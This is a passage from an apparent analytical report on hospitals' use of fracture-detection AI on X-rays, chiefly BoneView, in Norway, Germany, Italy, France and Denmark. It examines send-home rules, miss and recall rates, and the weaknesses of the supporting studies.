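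Some of the published savings are estimates rather than counts. AuntMinnie's preview of Tveiten's talk, *Chest x-ray AI evaluated in clinical routine at a Norwegian hospital*, which is about the fracture program despite its title, gave earlier figures of 20,083 examinations, 4,697 patients sent home and 2,348.5 consultations avoided. The last figure is exactly half of 4,697, so the team had apparently assumed that every second patient would otherwise have seen a doctor. The program also had no comparison group. Tveiten told Antonopoulos that the trust had not introduced it as a study and had measured its effects in retrospect. The program almost certainly reduced waiting, since patients who leave straight after the X-ray don't wait to see a doctor, but the exact savings are uncertain.

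The figure of 8,500 also seems low. If a little over half of the answers were negative, about 19,000 of the 35,000 patients had a negative result, and fewer than half of those went directly home. But Severinsen and colleagues write that radiographers send most AI-negative patients home. The 8,500 may include only patients who would otherwise have gone back to the emergency department to wait, and not patients referred by a GP, who would have gone home anyway. If so, more than 8,500 people went home on the basis of the program's answer.

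The program saved radiologists no time, although relieving them had been its main aim. In January 2024 a commentary from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, *Ability to identify bone fractures tells us something important about AI*, still credited the program with easing their workload. By the end of that year Tveiten was reporting little or no reduction in reading time. The Norwegian Centre for E-health Research's *Five Years That Transformed Patient Flow*, which sums up the follow-up research, concludes that the trust did not reach this goal in the period. Radiologists saved no time because they still read every image, but they gained flexibility, since they could take urgent and complicated scans first and leave the fractures until the next day.

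The radiographers had more work to do. They had to wait one to five minutes per patient for the program's result, and a radiographer may take up to 60 X-rays in a shift. Some told the researchers that they had new responsibilities without extra training or pay. Others liked the wider role, and according to Philips, some set up a scoreboard to compete with the AI. The imaging department also carried most of the cost, while the emergency department and the patients got most of the benefit.

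### One month of answers at Bærum

The main safety evidence is a study by the Brurberg team that covers January 2024, a few months after the launch. The *European Journal of Radiology* published it in March 2026. AuntMinnieEurope reports 1,052 examinations, with 24 false negatives and 77 false positives, a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%.

These numbers don't quite match. A sensitivity of 95% with 24 misses implies about 480 examinations with an injury, and a specificity of 90% with 77 false alarms implies about 770 without one. That makes roughly 1,250 examinations, not 1,052. The smaller number is probably the set in which the team could compare the program's answer with the radiographer's decision. If the total was about 1,250, BoneView gave about 717 negative answers, of which 24, or 3.3%, were wrong. Because there were so few misses, the true rate could be anywhere from about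 2.3% to 4.9%.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Miss rate among negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, 634 validation cases | 92.6% | 97.1% | 5.0% |
| BoneView, same 634 cases | 90.7% | 91.7% | 6.2% |
| BoneView, January 2024 | 95% | 90% | about 3.3% (calculated) |

The program seems to have done better in use than in the validation, although close to 40% of the patients had an injury in both. Chance could explain part of the gap, as could differences in how the two teams decided what was on the image. If the validation team searched old cases more thoroughly than a radiologist does in a routine report, it would have found more small fractures that BoneView had missed. The drop from 6.2% to 3.3% does not reflect an improvement in the software, which does not learn from the trust's images.

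Half of the 24 false negatives were in X-rays of the knee and lower leg, which made up only 12% of the examinations. These X-rays were therefore about seven times as likely as the others to end in a miss. If BoneView called the same share of X-rays negative for every body part, about one in seven of its negative results for the knee and lower leg was wrong, compared with one in 50 elsewhere. That estimate rests on a dozen misses, and AuntMinnieEurope does not break them down into fractures and joint effusions. Even so, keeping every AI-negative knee and lower-leg patient for a doctor would have prevented half the misses at Bærum, but roughly one patient in eight would have lost the shorter wait.

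The false alarms matter less to a patient's safety, but they add patients to the emergency department. BoneView had labelled 57% of the 77 false alarms as doubtful rather than positive, so a radiologist would have looked at those images before anyone treated the patient. Most of the 77 were supposed fractures, but 15 were supposed bone lesions and five were supposed dislocations. Severinsen's 2025 presentation of the follow-up research, *Implementering av kommersiell KI*, lists an increase in false positives among the things orthopaedic surgeons now have to deal with.

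### How often the radiographers corrected the program

When BoneView's answer is negative, the radiographer, who has seen the patient and positioned the injured limb, provides a check before the patient goes home. At Bærum, the radiographers went against BoneView in 204 of the 1,052 examinations (19%). They did so in 28 of the 85 cases where it was wrong (33%) and in 176 of the 965 where it was right (18%).

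The radiographers were almost twice as likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong as when it was right. But they let two thirds of its wrong answers through, which makes them a weak safeguard against missed fractures. About six in seven of their overrides went against a correct answer.

Radiographers can have good reason to overrule BoneView even when its answer is correct. A radiographer may keep a patient with a negative X-ray because the wrist is badly swollen, and the patient loses only an evening. BoneView cannot tell an old fracture from a new one or take account of the patient's history, so a radiographer who sends home a patient with a long-healed break overrules a "correct" positive and helps the patient. It would be dangerous, however, to send home someone whose fresh fracture the program had found. AuntMinnieEurope does not say how many such cases there were, but it reports that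 radiographers using the program did better than the program alone, and that overrides changed the treatment pathway of almost 20% of patients.

The account also doesn't separate the 28 successful overrides into missed injuries and false alarms. The radiographers could have caught all 24 false negatives or none of them. If they caught missed injuries at the same rate as other errors, they stopped about eight of the 24 patients from leaving, and about 16 left the hospital with an injury that nobody had noticed. The true number of catches may well be lower, because missed injuries are probably harder to catch than false alarms. The AI marks a false alarm with a box that the radiographer can check, but after a negative result the radiographer has to search the whole image again, with less training than a radiologist and the next patient waiting.

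Outcomes for the patients who left are also mostly unreported. The team thought only one miss, the finger fracture, might have mattered, but AuntMinnieEurope does not report how long the delay was or how the finger healed. The team itself judged that the other false negatives did not matter, and it came from the trust that runs the program.

### The patients nobody has counted

The Bærum results allow a rough estimate for the 8,500 patients the trust had sent home by December 2024. At a miss rate of 3.3%, BoneView would have been wrong about roughly 280 of them. At Bærum, one in 24 misses delayed treatment in a way that could have affected the patient. The same rate would mean about a dozen such patients among those sent home. Because that rate is based on a single patient, the real number could be zero or as high as 60. It is probably towards the lower end, since the 8,500 include only patients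 the radiographers were willing to send home.

The trust could replace this guess with a count, because every recall requires a telephone call and a new appointment, and the hospital keeps records of both. But Vestre Viken did not report, in the December 2024 presentation or the later accounts, how many of the 8,500 it recalled, how long after the X-ray it reached them, how many needed a cast or an operation, or how many went to another clinic because they were still in pain. Philips' 2026 document gives totals for a larger group but also omits these figures.

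The five-year follow-up research doesn't fill this gap, because the researchers did not track patients after they left. Severinsen's presentation lists greater patient safety and a lower risk of misdiagnosis among the benefits to patients, but the interviews can establish only that staff believe this. They do explain well why staff came to trust the program. The presentation leaves open how hospitals should monitor such a program after introducing it, who should do it and for how long.

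Meanwhile, clinics in northern Norway, in Stavanger and in the south-east also send patients home when BoneView finds no injury, according to Helse Bergen's procedure. According to Severinsen, all the health trusts in central Norway introduced the program in 2025, and each trust in the south-east that adopted it carried out its own validation. Repeating the accuracy test at every hospital is sensible because patients and equipment differ, but a test before the launch cannot show how many patients a hospital will later have to call back.

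### Plans to leave some negatives unread

Radiologists have saved no time because they still over-read the X-rays, so dropping the over-read is an obvious temptation. Malmer-Høvik's slides describe two further phases. In one, orthopaedic surgeons would treat AI-positive patients with the program's support and without a radiologist's report. In the other, radiologists would stop reporting a selection of the AI-negative X-rays. The trust intends to base each phase on a study and to publish the one on AI-negative X-rays. According to Philips, the trust aims to have 10% of examinations across all kinds of imaging processed autonomously by 2026, and up to 20% by 2030, under radiologists' supervision.

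People inside the trust disagree about whether BoneView could work alone. Tveiten sees potential for autonomous use in selected examinations, because the program came close to the radiologists in some parts of the body. Radiologists told Severinsen and colleagues that it made too many mistakes to work alone. At Bærum, it missed a great deal in the knee and lower leg but little elsewhere, which partly supports both views. A careful selection would therefore leave knees and lower legs to the radiologists.

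The figure of one consequential miss in 24 cannot justify leaving AI-negative images unread, because it comes from a hospital where a radiologist still read every image, normally within days, and could call the patient back.

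## Vestfold, Norway: a hospital's written rules for AI-negative patients

Public information about Vestre Viken's workflow comes mostly from talks, slides and interviews. The neighbouring trust, Sykehuset i Vestfold, has set out its rules in a six-page guideline, last changed on 30 March 2026, which was the source of the earlier example of the injured wrist. The guideline is detailed enough to work out where any patient should be sent at any hour. Its instructions are sensible for most patients, but hard to defend for a patient who gets an uncertain answer after nine in the evening. The guideline contains no results, so it doesn't show how closely staff follow it or how many fractures they miss.

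### Who goes home by default

The rules cover emergency referrals from GPs, out-of-hours doctors and the trust's injury clinic. They also cover check X-rays after a doctor has put a dislocated shoulder or elbow back in place. Patients must be at least three years old. The trust allows BoneView for 13 examinations: shoulder, upper arm, elbow, forearm, wrist, hand, pelvis, hip, thigh, knee, lower leg, ankle and foot.

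BoneView's full range is wider than Vestfold's list. It starts at age two and includes the chest and most of the spine, according to *Artificial intelligence-guided distal radius fracture detection on plain radiographs*. Leaving out the spine, as Vestfold does, is prudent because an unstable fracture there can injure the spinal cord. North Denmark also excludes the spine, according to sundhed.dk. Vestfold's list seems to avoid the collarbone and upper ribs too, but radiographers will still see both on shoulder X-rays, and the trust warns that BoneView can misjudge them.

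AI-negative patients in Vestfold go home with an information sheet unless the referral asks for something else. In North Denmark, they go on to the emergency department unless the referring doctor has written that they may go home if the AI finds no fracture. The Danish doctor must also have agreed a follow-up plan with the patient, and should not use the scheme for anyone who may need further advice or a support bandage. A doctor in Vestfold who forgets to ask for a review may cause a patient who needed one to be sent home, whereas forgetting the written permission in North Denmark only makes the patient wait unnecessarily.

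### The six exceptions

Sykehuset i Vestfold lists six situations in which an AI-negative patient stays. The hospital doesn't give its reasons, so the table gives general medical reasons instead.

| Who stays despite a negative answer | Why the answer is not enough |
|---|---|
| A patient in whom the radiographer sees or suspects a fracture | The program can miss even obvious fractures |
| A patient who, in the radiographer's judgement, needs a doctor | Severe swelling or a numb hand can point to an injury that the X-ray does not show |
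| A child with a suspected elbow fracture | Much of a young elbow is cartilage, which is invisible on X-ray |
| A patient with a suspected scaphoid fracture | The first X-ray often looks normal |
| A patient with a suspected thumb injury | A torn ligament can leave the thumb unstable with every bone intact |
| A patient with a mallet finger (a drooping fingertip) or another tendon injury in the hand | Tendons barely show on X-ray |

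Even a better program would not remove the need for the scaphoid exception. Blood enters the bone mainly at the end nearer the fingers, so a break across the middle can cut off the other end, which may then die or fail to heal. Doctors therefore treat on suspicion, as in Nijmegen. The program may also be less accurate on this bone. Bruun, Müller and Nybing tested a fracture AI with an overall sensitivity of 89% and found that it was less accurate on irregular short bones, which include those of the wrist.

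A child's elbow hardens into bone from several centres that appear over years, and a centre can be mistaken for a broken-off fragment or the reverse. Some elbow fractures also endanger the nerves and artery to the hand. Severinsen and colleagues list children among the groups in which BoneView has limitations. Vestfold sets no upper age for this exception, while North Denmark sets one of 15.

Patients with thumb or tendon injuries risk leaving without treatment that works best early. A torn thumb ligament can get caught behind neighbouring tissue, and then it heals only after surgery. A mallet finger usually needs a splint worn continuously for weeks, but a patient who has just read that nothing is broken has little reason to seek one.

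The rule is less strict for elbow, scaphoid and thumb injuries more than 48 hours old. In these cases, the radiographer phones a nurse at the injury clinic, who decides whether the patient should come in. An old scaphoid fracture still needs treatment, so this is safe only if the nurse asks the right questions.

Several of the exceptions depend on what the referring doctor or nurse wrote. Under Sykehuset i Vestfold's *Ekstremitetsskader. Henvisning til radiologisk undersøkelse* (2023), they should state which side is injured, how the injury happened, how much force was involved and where it hurts. A referral that reads only "fall, sore wrist" triggers none of these exceptions unless the radiographer questions the patient.

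The list also has gaps that experience at the trust or its neighbour could fill. It has no exception for the knee and lower leg, where half of BoneView's misses at Bærum occurred. It also has no exception for patients with an artificial joint, although the trust warns its radiographers that BoneView can miss a fracture around an implant.

Hips are a harder case because an older person with a cracked but undisplaced hip can sometimes still walk, and if the bone then slips, a small operation may become a large one. At the hospital studied in *Artificial intelligence‐based diagnosis of non‐displaced femoral neck fractures*, the trauma team often ordered a CT on clinical judgement, especially at night, regardless of the X-ray report. Vestfold has a separate fast track for fractures of the upper thigh bone, which may catch most of these patients. For someone who arrives with an ordinary referral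 for a sore hip, the guideline's only protection is the radiographer's judgement.

### Uncertain answers after nine in the evening

When BoneView is uncertain, the patient's route depends on the clock.

| AI's answer | 08:00 to 21:00 | 21:00 to 08:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Injury clinic | Registration at the emergency centre |
| Uncertain | Injury clinic | Home |
| Negative, with an exception | Injury clinic | Registration at the emergency centre |
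| Negative, without an exception | Home | Home |

Some patients also go home during the day, after being told that their GP will receive the result. This applies when the program flags only a possible bone lesion or joint fluid, and to everyone with an uncertain result whose X-ray was taken in Larvik, one of the trust's sites. Patients with a definite finding of a lesion or fluid also go home, unless the fluid is in the knee or elbow, where it is often the only visible sign of a fracture.

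The trust does not explain the night rule, but there are plausible reasons for it. The injury clinic takes patients only until 21:00, many uncertain answers are false alarms, and a small fracture in a hand or foot can usually wait until morning. Holding these patients overnight would keep people with sore ankles awake for hours among seriously ill patients.

The figures from Vestre Viken are evidence against it. At the trust's usual rate of 6% to 8%, about 75 to 100 of Bærum's roughly 1,250 examinations would have had a doubtful answer. By AuntMinnieEurope's figures, 44 of those were false alarms, so between 40% and 55% showed a real finding, compared with about 3% of examinations with a negative answer.

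Suppose 1,000 patients with that mix came at night. About 530 would have a negative answer, and 17 or 18 of them would have an injury. About 70 would have an uncertain answer, and 30 to 40 of them would have a real finding. Sending both groups home, rather than just the negative group, would raise the number who leave with something undetected from about 18 to about 50. This rough estimate assumes that Vestfold uses the same thresholds and sees similar patients at night, and it includes some patients with fluid or lesions who would also go home during the day.

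Keeping them looks like a modest amount of extra work. About 400 of the same 1,000 patients would have a positive answer, and the emergency centre already registers those at night. Adding the 70 would mean about one more patient for every six it already registers.

Other hospitals keep such patients. At Vestre Viken they wait for a radiologist, and North Denmark sends anyone with a suspected fracture to the emergency department. The Dutch hospital SKB Winterswijk sends doubtful cases there too, according to Skipr's *SKB Winterswijk laat botbreuken door AI herkennen*, and a radiologist reads the AI-negative images the next day. At Tergooi, any possible abnormality means an immediate referral to the emergency department, according to ICT&health's *AI BoneView helpt Tergooi bij analyse röntgenbeelden*, and the program saves most time in the evenings and at weekends. At the Catharina hospital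 in Eindhoven, radiographers consult a radiologist if they are in doubt or disagree with the AI. ICT&health's *AI verkort wachttijden bij onderzoek naar botbreuken* reports that these direct consultations fell by 70%, so asking about doubtful cases need not overload the radiologists.

The wording also has an effect that the trust probably did not intend. The six exceptions apply only to negative answers, so a child who comes in at ten in the evening with a suspected elbow fracture stays if BoneView finds nothing, but goes home if BoneView marks a possible fracture as uncertain. The trust does require a thorough look at the images before any patient moves on, and a sensible radiographer would keep the child there, but would have to break the written rule to do so.

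Follow-up is also least clear for these patients. Recall through the injury clinic's nurse is for false negatives. A fracture that BoneView marked as uncertain doesn't count as a false negative, and the guideline doesn't say who should call that patient. Staff probably use the same telephone number anyway.

As written, the rule that sends uncertain cases home at night is not defensible. The guideline puts these cases first in the reading queue, but it doesn't guarantee that a radiologist will read the images before the clinic opens at 08:00, and it gives no one the job of calling. With both safeguards, the rule would be defensible for a stable injury of a finger or foot. Extending the six exceptions to uncertain answers would remove the rule's worst consequences with little extra work. The Larvik rule is even harder to justify, since by day a radiologist could probably look at the images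 while the patient waits.

### Known errors and the checks on them

Sykehuset i Vestfold tells its radiographers about seven kinds of error. BoneView can:

- call some obvious fractures negative;
- call fractures around an implant negative;
- misjudge the collarbone, breastbone and ribs;
- take old fractures for new ones;
- take a hip replacement for a dislocation;
- take the cement around an implant for a bone lesion;
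- take a child's growth plates for fractures.

The last four are false alarms, which mostly waste time. The trust wants radiographers to examine the images themselves because the program misses fractures, including obvious ones. They need not wait for the program if they can see a fracture or dislocation, and they phone the injury clinic ahead about what the trust calls "ugly fractures". If they disagree with the AI, they note this in the remarks on the referral. At Bærum, though, radiographers did not correct two thirds of the program's wrong answers, so a warning list and a careful look will not catch most misses.

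The stronger safeguard is that a radiologist or reporting radiographer reports every examination the AI has analysed. They add the AI's false positives and false negatives to a separate worklist, which three named staff check "regularly", though the rules set no interval. Like the forms in Nijmegen, this list will be incomplete if busy people forget to add to it.

Every examination sent to BoneView also enters a second worklist automatically, where the radiographer marks whether the patient went home or on to treatment. The trust could use the two worklists and the radiographers' remarks to calculate its miss rate among negatives and the number of injured patients it sent home, which Vestre Viken has not published. The guideline does not assign this calculation to anyone.

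If BoneView fails or cannot analyse an image, patients follow the older routine without AI. The radiographer immediately alerts the reception, the injury clinic and the people reading images, and reports the fault by telephone to the trust's IT provider, which takes such calls on weekdays from 08:00 to 15:00. This works when staff notice the breakdown, but a program that kept giving results after becoming less accurate, for example because of an update, would not trigger it. Vestfold's guideline has no step for regularly re-evaluating the program, which *AI in diagnostic radiology* (2026), a comparison of two versions of one fracture program, argues for because vendors update such software often.

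Vestfold's rules also set no deadline for the over-read, which is due "as soon as there is opportunity". Uncertain cases come first, so AI-negative ones wait longest when staff are short, and nobody is responsible for noticing an image that has gone unread for a week. North Denmark's next-working-day rule is better, although a patient X-rayed on the Wednesday evening before Easter would wait until the following Tuesday. Vestfold's recall system is well designed, with a named clinic and a telephone number, but it starts only when somebody opens the image.

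### Bergen: a doctor receives the AI's answer

In western Norway, radiographers drive to nursing homes with mobile X-ray equipment. Helse Bergen's *Henvisning til mobil røntgentjeneste fra sykehjem* (2025) describes a weekday, daytime service for homes within about an hour's drive, meant to spare frail patients a trip to hospital. Helse Bergen's 2026 procedure for the AI tool BoneView covers the bone X-rays taken this way, but not the chest X-rays that the service also takes, for example to look for pneumonia or heart failure.

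The radiographer sends the images to BoneView, gets an answer in about two minutes and passes it to the treating doctor if the doctor wants it. A note on the referral records whether this happened. The doctor then decides what to do, and a radiologist reports the images, often the same day or within a few days.

This removes much of the risk in Vestfold's default. A doctor responsible for the patient acts on the negative answer, and can weigh it against her screaming when someone moves her leg. The patient also stays where carers can see whether she gets worse.

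The patients are at higher risk, however. Many nursing-home residents have brittle bones, old fractures or artificial hips, which can cause several of the errors on Vestfold's list. The referral rules also remove the easiest cases, because if a fracture is clinically certain and needs surgery, the doctor must send the patient to hospital without a mobile X-ray. That is right for the patient, but it leaves BoneView with the less obvious fractures, and its sensitivity for those may well be lower than in the published studies.

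Helse Bergen is stricter about positive answers than negative ones. One of its doctors looks at the images before its staff treat a patient, either in the nursing home or at the hospital. A negative answer can determine the patient's care until the radiologist's report arrives. The procedure has no list of exceptions or known errors like Vestfold's, and no separate routine for alerting the nursing home if the radiologist finds a fracture that BoneView missed. The procedure was still under development in June 2026, when the trust was planning for radiographers to treat uncomplicated fractures on site, on the instructions of a doctor at the injury clinic.

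## Leipzig, Milan and Kolding-Vejle: AI on the night shift and corrections the next day

The Norwegian trusts send patients home based on the AI result but have not published how many they call back. Hospitals in Germany, Italy and Denmark have counted such corrections, but they use AI differently. There, a doctor or nurse examines the patient, looks at the X-ray alongside the AI result and decides on treatment, and a specialist reviews the images the next day. Their counts therefore show whether AI helps the person on duty make fewer mistakes, not whether a patient can safely leave on the AI result alone. Nearly all the X-rays were of limbs, and none of the studies covers chest disease or CT.

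### AI on every second day in Leipzig

At the university hospital in Leipzig, surgical residents with between three months and four years of experience read children's X-rays from 16:30 to 07:30. The next day, at least two paediatric radiologists review all the images at a conference, and the hospital recalls a child if the first diagnosis needs correcting. Deffaa, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection*, used this routine to test a program from Milvue, which also made the software in the Valenciennes study. Between April and September 2025, the residents could see the program's answer every second day. The study included 667 children aged 2 to 18 with a suspected limb fracture, and 44% of them had a fracture.

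The hospital had to correct the diagnosis and recall the child in 35 of 405 cases (8.6%) without AI and 15 of 262 (5.7%) with it. Recalls were therefore about a third less common with AI (risk ratio 0.66). The correction led to a substantial change of treatment for eight children without AI and one with it. Deffaa and colleagues counted a change as substantial if it meant an operation, starting or stopping a drug other than a painkiller, or a change to a cast or splint that lasted more than a week.

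The Leipzig study was quasi-randomised because doctors saw the AI's answer on alternating days rather than for children chosen at random. Alternating days spreads both conditions evenly over the summer, and because a week has an odd number of days, each Saturday with AI is followed a week later by one without it. The weakness is that staff know in advance which condition is coming and may enrol different kinds of patients in each, as Mathe, Johnson and colleagues (2015) explain in *Alternation as a form of allocation for quality improvement studies*. They used alternation in two Canadian diabetes trials. In one the groups were similar, but in the other the patients who received the new programme were three years younger on average, possibly by chance. In Leipzig, families had to consent during the emergency visit, and only 667 of 1,515 eligible children took part, which left plenty of room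 for such selection.

The program also failed on about 16 days, or about one in six of the planned AI days, because hard drives broke, someone accidentally shut down servers, and the hospital's firewall blocked the connection. This matters to any hospital that wants to send patients home on such a program's answer. Following their protocol, Deffaa and colleagues counted the children from those days in the group without AI. At the study's average of three to four children a day, about 60 of the 405 would have been in the AI group if the equipment had worked.

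To measure the effect of assigning a treatment, Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, recommends keeping every participant in the group they were assigned to. If the hospital recalled 8.6% of those 60 children too, moving them back to the AI group would raise that group's rate to about 6.3% and the risk ratio to about 0.73. The original 0.66 is the better estimate of how much the AI's answer helps a resident who can see it, provided the failures were unrelated to the patients. The higher ratio is closer to the effect a hospital would get from buying the AI, because it includes the breakdowns.

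Neither ratio is precise. The 95% confidence interval for the published one runs from 0.37 to 1.19, so the AI could have prevented almost two thirds of recalls or caused about a fifth more. At the rate without AI, about 23 of the 262 children would have been recalled, but 15 were. The apparent benefit is therefore about eight fewer children recalled, or four fewer counting only changes of treatment. A study would need roughly 2,500 children to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

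A Bayesian analysis by Deffaa and colleagues gave an 86% probability that AI reduced recalls and an 89% probability that it reduced treatment changes. They consider this limited evidence, which is fair. They also doubt that a larger study would be worth the effort, because the effect is small. That is harder to accept, because if the difference is real, AI would spare 29 children in every 1,000 a return visit, and 16 in every 1,000 would get the right treatment a day earlier. AI made no clear difference to how long the children stayed, how confident the residents felt or how often they asked a senior colleague for help.

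An earlier experiment at the same hospital suggests that a benefit of about this size is plausible. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, Ziegner, Pape and colleagues (2025) asked three residents to read 1,672 past examinations, first alone and then with a different program, RBfracture. The share of correct diagnoses rose from 87.5% to 90.1%, or 26 more per 1,000. With the program, the residents corrected 4.1% of the diagnoses but changed 1.5% from right to wrong, so they made about one new mistake for every three they corrected.

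Ziegner and colleagues also tested the program alone on 25 fractures of the radial condyle, on the outer side of a child's elbow, which can disturb the arm's growth if doctors miss them. It found only 68% of these fractures, compared with 92% of injured children in the main sample. This result seems to support Vestfold's rule that a child with a suspected elbow fracture stays even when the AI finds no fracture.

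### Before and after AI in Milan, Poitiers and Kolding-Vejle

The other hospitals compared a period before AI was introduced with a period after. This design is weaker than alternating days, because anything else that changed between the two periods can look like an effect of the AI.

The Galeazzi-Sant'Ambrogio hospital in Milan specialises in orthopaedics and has no radiologist at night. An orthopaedist with five to 30 years of experience reads the X-rays, and a radiologist reviews them the next morning. If the two disagree, they fill in a form and enter the patient in a register, and the hospital can recall the patient. *Fracture Detection on Bone Radiographs* (Albano, Vignati and colleagues, 2026) used this register to compare the five months before the hospital introduced BoneView in February 2025 with the five months after. The hospital recalled 31 of 13,813 patients (0.22%) before and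 27 of 14,842 (0.18%) after.

The difference could easily be due to chance. The ratio of the two rates is 0.81, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 1.4 (calculated from the counts). Even if BoneView had reduced recalls by a third, as in Leipzig, the hospital would have needed about 50,000 patients in each period to have a good chance of detecting the reduction.

Correcting a missed fracture changed the treatment of nine patients before BoneView and seven after. Albano and colleagues print these as 0.0006% and 0.0005% of patients, but the counts give 0.065% and 0.047%, or about one patient in 1,500 and one in 2,100. They seem to have added a percent sign to the proportions without multiplying by 100. None of the 16 patients needed an operation that the orthopaedist had not already planned. A delay until the next morning therefore seems to do little harm when an experienced orthopaedist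 has examined a minor injury.

After February, the radiologist who checked the X-rays in the morning could also see BoneView's marks. This may have hidden an improvement, because a radiologist with AI help may find fractures that would have gone unnoticed in the autumn. In the second period, the hospital took extra X-rays of three recalled patients after the radiologist and orthopaedist had discussed places that BoneView had marked. It took none in the first period. The change could also have made the results look better than they were, because if a negative result from BoneView reassured both readers, a fracture they missed would not have entered the register as a discrepancy. Albano and colleagues believe that this does not weaken the study, and cite a meta-analysis in which AI raised readers' sensitivity from 67% to 80%. But if AI helps the radiologist that much, the standard for judging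 the orthopaedists changed halfway through the study.

An earlier comparison at the university hospital in Poitiers, France, had the same problem. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence Software for Limb Radiographic Fracture Recognition* (Herpe, Nelken and colleagues, 2024) compared the first half of 2020, without AI, with the first half of 2021, when emergency doctors and radiologists both had an early version of BoneView. The radiologist's report came 24 to 72 hours after the patient had left. The emergency doctor and the radiologist disagreed about whether there was a fracture in 118 of 1,780 patients (6.6%) without AI and 98 of 1,940 (5.1%) with it. The difference was barely statistically significant.

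Herpe and colleagues describe this as a 17% fall, which matches the drop in the raw count from 118 to 98, but the second period had more patients, and the rate fell by 24%. Discrepancies that mattered to the patient's care fell from 3.7% of all patients (65 cases) to 2.7% (53 cases). The paper reports no change in these because they made up 55% of all discrepancies in the first period and 54% in the second, but that share held steady because unimportant discrepancies fell too. The drop in important discrepancies could still be chance, but it is more favourable than the paper's conclusion implies.

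The first period in Poitiers included France's initial Covid-19 lockdown, and the second had more than three times as many shoulder X-rays. A change in the mix of injuries could explain some of the improvement.

Lillebaelt Hospital in Denmark, which has emergency departments in Kolding and Vejle, saw no improvement. Doctors, trauma nurses, medical students and chiropractic staff there read the emergency X-rays first. Every weekday, an orthopaedic doctor and a reporting radiographer or radiologist review all of them at an "injury conference". In *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use*, Jul, Dybdahl and colleagues (2026) examined the conference lists for February in three successive years, while the hospital was introducing RBfracture.

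| February | Availability of AI | Patients reviewed | New treatment plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | None | 1,493 | 115 (7.7%) |
| 2024 | 15:00 to 08:00 | 1,268 | 106 (8.4%) |
| 2025 | All day | 1,282 | 109 (8.5%) |

The small rise could easily be due to chance. The counts are consistent with anything from a 14% fall to a 42% rise between 2023 and 2025. Using the same month each year avoids most seasonal differences, although an icier February can still bring more broken wrists.

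AI may still have reduced missed fractures despite this result. A patient's plan may change at the conference because the senior doctor wants a different cast for a fracture that everyone had seen, and AI cannot prevent that. Jul and colleagues could not tell why each plan changed or why staff phoned a patient. If a third of the new plans followed from misread X-rays and AI prevented a third of those, the number of new plans would fall by only about a ninth, which is probably too small a drop to detect in a study of this size.

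### Answers that came late or went unread

AI also cannot help a clinician who does not look at its answer, and in Kolding-Vejle many probably did not. The program's answer appeared on average eight minutes after the hospital's image archive received an X-ray, and between 6 and 23 minutes after in the cases that Jul and colleagues timed. If a clinician already had the image open, the answer appeared only after they closed and reopened the image. Someone who opened an X-ray as soon as it arrived could therefore treat the patient without seeing the AI's answer. The manufacturer attributed the fault to the archive, and the hospital never found the cause.

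In a staff survey, 38 of 56 respondents said they read X-rays every day, but only 17 used the program every day. As reasons for not using it, 21 people cited the delay, 14 a lack of trust in the answer, and five their own certainty about the diagnosis. The hospital did not record whether anyone had looked at the AI's answer for a particular patient. The February figures therefore describe a hospital where AI was available, which may be quite different from one where everybody used it.

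A similar gap appeared among radiologists in Budapest, who could choose whether to consult BoneView. Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues (2026), in *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography*, found that the radiologists detected 89% of fractures before they had the program and 90% when they could use it. The program alone detected 93.5% of fractures on the X-rays from the second period. It marked 57 fractures that the radiologists left out of their reports. Some of the radiologists may have rejected the marks, and others may never have looked at them.

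A send-home scheme does not have this problem in the same form, because the radiographer has to wait for the result before the patient can leave. But staff must be able to tell a negative result from one that has not arrived. In Kolding-Vejle, RBfracture adds a copy of the X-ray to the end of the series, with a red box around any suspected fracture. A copy without a box means the program found no suspected fracture, while a missing copy means the result has not arrived. Someone in a hurry could confuse the two, since neither shows a red box.

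### Why staff doubted the negative answers

In the same survey, 54 of the 56 staff who responded felt more confident that there was a fracture when the program found one. Only 32 felt more confident in ruling one out when it found nothing, and 21 said they did not.

Jul and colleagues find this surprising, because developers usually design such programs to miss as few fractures as possible, even if that means more false alarms. Negative answers should then be more reliable than positive ones. This was the case in Leipzig, where an older version of RBfracture was right in 93% of its negative answers and 82% of its positive ones.

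The staff's view still makes sense given how much each answer adds to what they already know. Suppose the program has the 93% sensitivity and 95% specificity of the earlier worked example, and the examination suggests a 10% chance of a fracture. A positive answer raises that chance to 67%, which changes what the clinician will do. A negative answer raises the chance that the bone is intact from 90% to 99%, which mostly confirms what the clinician already thought.

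But if the wrist is swollen and bent and the clinician puts the chance of a fracture at 60%, a negative answer from the program still leaves a chance of about 10%, so the clinician is right to doubt it. Several respondents wrote that they trusted the program only alongside their own clinical assessment.

Thirty of the 86 people eligible for the survey did not answer it, and staff may behave differently at night from how their answers about trust suggest. Experiments on automation bias test that behaviour more directly. But the respondents' doubt is a safeguard that a send-home scheme partly gives up, because patients leave without a hospital doctor or nurse examining them.

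### Why recall rates range from 0.2% to over 8%

Without AI, the hospital in Leipzig recalled about 39 times as large a share of its patients as the one in Milan. This ratio doesn't measure how well the doctors at the two hospitals performed relative to each other.

| | First reader | Patients counted | What counts as a change | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leipzig | Surgical residents | Children with limb injuries, out of hours | Corrected diagnosis and recall | 8.6% | 5.7% |
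| Leipzig | Surgical residents | The same children | Substantial change of treatment | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| Kolding-Vejle | Doctors, nurses and students | Everyone reviewed at the conference | New treatment plan | 7.7% | 8.5% |
| Poitiers | Senior emergency doctors | Adults with limb injuries who went home without a CT | Any disagreement about a fracture | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Poitiers | Senior emergency doctors | The same adults | Disagreement that mattered to care | 3.7% | 2.7% |
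| Milan | Orthopaedists | Patients with minor injuries, at night | Recall entered in the register | 0.22% | 0.18% |
| Milan | Orthopaedists | The same patients | Change of treatment | 0.065% | 0.047% |

Experience explains some of the difference, since a resident three months into the job will misread more X-rays than an orthopaedist who has treated fractures for 20 years. Children's X-rays are also harder to read, and 44% of the children in Leipzig had a fracture, so the residents had many chances to miss one. In Poitiers, Herpe and colleagues excluded patients who were admitted or sent for a CT scan, which removed many of the more serious injuries.

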